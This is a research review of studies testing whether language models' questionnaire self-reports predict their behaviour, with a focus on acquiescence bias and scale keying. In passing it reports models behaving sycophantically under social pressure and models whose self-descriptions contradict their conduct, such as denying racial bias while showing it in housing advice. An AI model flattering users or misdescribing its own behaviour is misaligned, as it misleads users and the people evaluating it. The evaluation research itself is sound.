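| Scale | Statements | Originally reverse-keyed | Effect of agreeing |
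|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | 18 | Lowers the score |
| Deference | 26 | 17 | Lowers the score |
| Guardedness | 16 | 10 | Raises the score |
| Boldness | 10 | 2 | Raises the score |
| Verbosity | 19 | 2 | Raises the score |

Almost half of the 100 statements were originally reverse-keyed, but within each scale, agreeing with any statement moves the score in the same direction. Each score is therefore the model's average agreement with the scale's statements, or 6 minus that average. None of the five scales is balanced, and under the additive model each score contains the full directional bias.

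This could be harmless for some statements, because a reverse-keyed statement for one dimension can describe the same habit as a forward-keyed statement for another. For example, rarely mentioning related topics indicates low proactive initiative, and doing only what the user asked indicates high compliance.

That explanation fails when the statements come from the same dimension. The responsiveness scale includes both "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification" and a statement about following instructions exactly. A model scores as more responsive if it rejects both. Gemma 3 27B, the lowest scorer, averaged 4.51 across the 29 statements, so it almost certainly agreed with some that contradict each other.

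The 12 statements about volunteering extra help show the problem most clearly. The four forward-keyed statements all ended up in the verbosity scale, and the eight reverse-keyed statements all ended up in the responsiveness scale. If the answers mainly reflected a trait, all 12 would load on one factor, with opposite signs for the two kinds. A strong directional bias followed by rotation would separate them this way.

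The standardised scores that Contreras published for each model allow a rough estimate of how much the five scales have in common. When all five are scored so that a high number means agreement, the ten correlations between them are all positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.64 and averaging about 0.32. If the scales shared only a tendency to agree, that tendency would account for about a third of the differences between models. This is much less than the share Meyer and colleagues attributed to bias with items written for people, but the estimate is based on only 25 models and on the assumption that the scales are otherwise unrelated.

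Another problem is that differences in deference scores depend largely on whether a model agrees or strongly agrees with a good description of itself. Models scored between 1.01 and 1.98, which means their average answers to the 26 statements were between about 4 (agree) and 5 (strongly agree). Many of these statements are flattering, such as one about matching the length of a reply to the complexity of the question.

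Contreras acknowledges that acquiescence may have raised the alphas, but reports that forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements within a scale differ by at most 0.22 points. If this comparison uses the final scoring, it can't detect acquiescence, because the bias moves both kinds of statement in the same direction. The study did not model agreement as a separate factor.

### Comparing self-descriptions with behaviour

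Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests to measure behaviour, four for each factor, and collected five replies to each from every model. One user asks when the Roman Empire fell, which a verbose model might answer at unnecessary length. Another plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes and asks for thoughts.

A group of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 replies, and three language models rated all 2,500. The rating statements appeared at random in forward or reversed wording, so a rater's tendency to agree could not consistently favour any model. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

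| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model ratings | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and the rating models agreed moderately well about how the 25 models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions hardly matched the human ratings. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness because its human ratings were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

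Noisy ratings explain only part of the gap. The ratings' reliability capped the correlations the study could observe at 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the scale. Correcting for this still leaves four of the five correlations between −0.18 and 0.26. The correlation for verbosity rises from 0.40 to 0.71, but the confidence interval for the uncorrected value runs from −0.18 to 0.70.

Even the result for verbosity depends heavily on one model. GPT-5.4 Nano rated itself 3.7 standard deviations less verbose than average, and people also found it unusually brief. The published standardised scores give a correlation of 0.35 for all 25 models, slightly below the reported 0.40, but only about 0.11 without GPT-5.4 Nano. Self-reported verbosity also correlated only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote.

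Contreras concludes that the gap comes from self-report itself, since the items no longer ask about human life. But the scales are unbalanced, so bias in the scores may also contribute by weakening their observed correlation with behaviour. A correlation of 0.50 between the unbiased part of a score and behaviour would appear as 0.41 if bias made up a third of the score's variance, and as 0.22 if it made up 80%. Bias of a third is too small to explain an average correlation of 0.09, but bias of 80% could hide a modest relationship.

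A tendency to agree can't affect the scenario items, because each one asks for a choice between four replies. Contreras compared scores on these items with scores on the rating items for the 12 original dimensions, where the keying was nearly balanced. Acquiescence should therefore have had little effect on either set of scores, yet the average correlation between them was −0.07. Five scenarios per dimension may be too few for a reliable measure, but the near-zero correlation makes it less likely that correcting for acquiescence alone would have produced scores that predict behaviour.

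### Sexism, racism and moral advice

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) also compared models with one another, but used questionnaires written for people, on sexism, racism and morality. To assess behaviour, they examined the models' reference letters for male and female candidates, neighbourhood recommendations for Black and white users, and advice on moral dilemmas.

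Scores on the different questionnaires seemed to relate to each other in sensible ways. Sexism and racism scores had a correlation of 0.47, as theory predicts. A shared tendency to agree with items could produce that correlation, but it wouldn't easily explain the correlation of −0.37 between hostile sexism and valuing fairness. With 17 models, however, both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a correlation of zero.

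The scores did not predict behaviour in the 16 models that could follow the instructions for the behavioural tasks. Correlations with the behavioural measures were weakly positive or negative, and negative for sexism and racism. Within some model families, larger models scored lower on the racism questionnaire but showed more racial bias in housing recommendations. Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about offensive opinions trigger safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

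Directional bias may have contributed too. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept the same answer on only 19% of the sexism items, and Llama 3.1 8B on 28% of the racism items. Models like these can get a high or low score without holding the corresponding opinion.

The behavioural measure for sexism is also questionable. It counts words from lists of stereotypes, and the list of "communal" words includes "him" and "her". Because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", ordinary grammar makes letters about women look more communal. A weak correlation between the questionnaire and this measure is therefore partly due to the measure.

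### Value rankings and probable replies

A uniform tendency to agree doesn't change how one model ranks its values, so comparing rankings avoids much of the acquiescence bias. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compares rankings for eight open-weight models. It also averages the answers over two directions of the rating scale, which should largely cancel a preference for high or low numbers.

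The behavioural profile was based on 104 real questions from chatbot users and people seeking personal advice, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had completed value and personality questionnaires and rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing benevolence, for example, if people who valued benevolence tended to identify with it. The researchers calculated the log-probability each model assigned to each reply and averaged these for every value and trait.

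The resulting value rankings had average correlations of 0.31 and 0.28 with rankings from the two PVQ versions. For the Big Five, the average correlations were 0.26 with the BFI-44 and 0.11 with a ten-item version. The two Big Five questionnaires correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.77. With only five traits to rank, correlations for individual models ranged from −0.50 to 0.90 on the BFI-44.

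A uniform bias cannot explain most of the gap for the values. The researchers point instead to the wording of the questionnaires, which makes it obvious what each item measures. When they rewrote the items to make this less obvious, the models answered items about the same value or trait less consistently. Demographic personas changed the questionnaire answers in human-like ways but did not change the reply probabilities in the same ways.

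The probability measure is also flawed, because a model may assign a reply a low probability for its length or phrasing rather than the values it expresses. Adjusting for length did not remove the gap. The test for people was also easier than the one for models. People's questionnaire answers only had to predict another self-report, namely which replies they identified with, and they did. The researchers did not observe what those people would have written.

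### When self-reports do predict behaviour

The most favourable results come from Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They argue that earlier studies asked overly general questions, and that broad personality traits rarely predict specific behaviour well in people either. They used the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that a person's attitudes, perceived social pressure and sense of control shape their intentions, which then predict their actions. Its questions are about the exact task, such as whether the respondent intends to flip cards carefully in a particular card game.

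Eleven models answered these questions and then did four tasks: a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of sycophancy under social pressure, a test of honesty about their own confidence, and a measure of stereotyped associations. Each model did this under about 54 conditions, which varied in temperature, random seed, system prompt and version of the questions. The correlations show whether a model acted differently in conditions where it had described itself differently.

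| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In a shared conversation, the average correlation across all four tasks was 0.25. Leaving out the stereotyped-associations task raises it to 0.40, similar to results for people. Kocielnik and colleagues justify the omission by noting that people's conscious intentions and unconscious associations often conflict too. But for someone using the questionnaire to choose a model, an answer that predicts the opposite behaviour is worse than an uninformative one. The Big Five predicted almost nothing in the same conditions, with correlations of at most 0.07 on the other three tasks.

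The questions can also change the behaviour they are supposed to predict. Some versions asked about one approach to a task, such as avoiding losses, and others about its opposite, such as seeking gains. Models tended to adopt whichever approach the questions described. For sycophancy, the models' stated intentions were fairly similar whether the questions and the task were in the same conversation or separate ones (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02). The self-report predicted sycophancy only when it was still in the conversation during the task.

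Honesty about confidence provides the best evidence that models' self-descriptions are still linked to their behaviour when the two are measured in separate conversations. But only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across the tasks as a whole. Giving models personas made their self-descriptions more stable but did not restore the link with behaviour in any of the other nine.

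### Why the studies disagree

These studies ask different questions, and a directional bias affects the answers differently.

| Study | What the correlation compares | Typical result | Effect of a constant bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | 25 models | 0.09 | Distorts the comparison |
| Jung and colleagues | 16 models | Weakly positive to negative | Distorts it unless the scale is balanced |
| *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* | Values or traits within each model | 0.11 to 0.31 | None for the order of values |
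| Kocielnik and colleagues | Conditions within each model | −0.66 to 0.67 | None |

A bias that stayed the same across all 54 conditions of the Kocielnik study would not affect a model's correlation, but it would move that model up or down in a ranking of 25. Results can therefore be positive within models and negligible between them. A model may act more cautiously whenever it describes itself as cautious, even if its descriptions don't show whether it is more cautious than other models.

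More specific questions don't seem to be enough on their own to predict a model's behavior. Contreras also asked about particular habits, and most of those self-reports failed in separate conversations. The Kocielnik questions were even more specific, since they named the task that followed. They had an advantage on three tasks, but it shrank or disappeared once the model could no longer see its answers.

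A questionnaire would be most useful if it predicted how a model behaves in later conversations, but most of the evidence suggests that it doesn't. Acquiescence bias explains some of this failure when researchers compare models, although the value rankings and the scenario items also predicted behaviour poorly in comparisons where the bias should matter little.

### Estimating bias and individuality together

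Researchers can avoid choosing between bias and individuality in advance by collecting many judgements and estimating both. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, with five repetitions, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. They split each rating into parts:

*y*<sub>*ijk*</sub> = μ + τ<sub>*i*</sub> + β<sub>*j*</sub> + ι<sub>*ij*</sub> + ε<sub>*ijk*</sub>

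μ is the overall average rating, τ is how far the models' average rating of word *i* is above or below μ, and β is model *j*'s general tendency to rate high or low. ι is the consistent difference specific to that model and word, and ε is the variation between repetitions. If every model rates "funeral" as unpleasant, one model may still rate it less unpleasant than expected, even after accounting for its generally high ratings. If that difference appears in all five repetitions, it is part of ι.

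Models' individual views (ι) accounted for an average of 16.9% of the variance, compared with 32.1% for their shared views. In simulated data with no individual views, ι stayed below 0.04%. The individual views also formed a pattern across scales. A model's deviations on one scale were between 1.7 and 3.4 times easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 scales than from other models' deviations.

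One response style could still be mistaken for individuality. β accounts for a model rating everything higher, but not for a model spreading its ratings further towards both ends of the scale. Such a model would differ from the others in opposite directions on pleasant and unpleasant words, and this difference would be included in ι. Differences in spread are unlikely to explain most of the result, because they would need a standard deviation of about 70% across models to produce the whole 16.9%.

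The equation needs one more term to measure traits with a questionnaire:

*x*<sub>*ijk*</sub> = μ + τ<sub>*i*</sub> + β<sub>*j*</sub> + *k*<sub>*i*</sub>θ<sub>*j*</sub> + ι<sub>*ij*</sub> + ε<sub>*ijk*</sub>

The keying, *k*, is the same as in the additive model, and θ is now the model's trait level relative to the average model. Separating β from θ still requires items keyed in both directions, however many repetitions there are. The term ι then measures how far a model's answers to particular items depart from what its trait and bias predict. Contreras's data have the necessary structure, with 25 models, 30 repetitions and statements keyed in both directions for each original dimension.

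Repeating each question matters because, as *Two Confounds in Cross-Model Value Comparison* (2026) warns, rankings based on one answer per question partly reflect how deterministic each model is. The software around a model can also affect its answers. In one test, a model that had refused one in ten forced choices answered them when given an agent's system prompt. Researchers who compare models through different products may therefore mistake a difference in instructions for a difference in values.

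Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the individuality they found predicts behaviour. Rating a word as moral or pleasant is still a judgement on a numerical scale, and a model could rate thousands of words distinctively but treat users the same way other models do. Testing this would require relating each model's θ or ι, instead of its raw score, to its replies in separate conversations.
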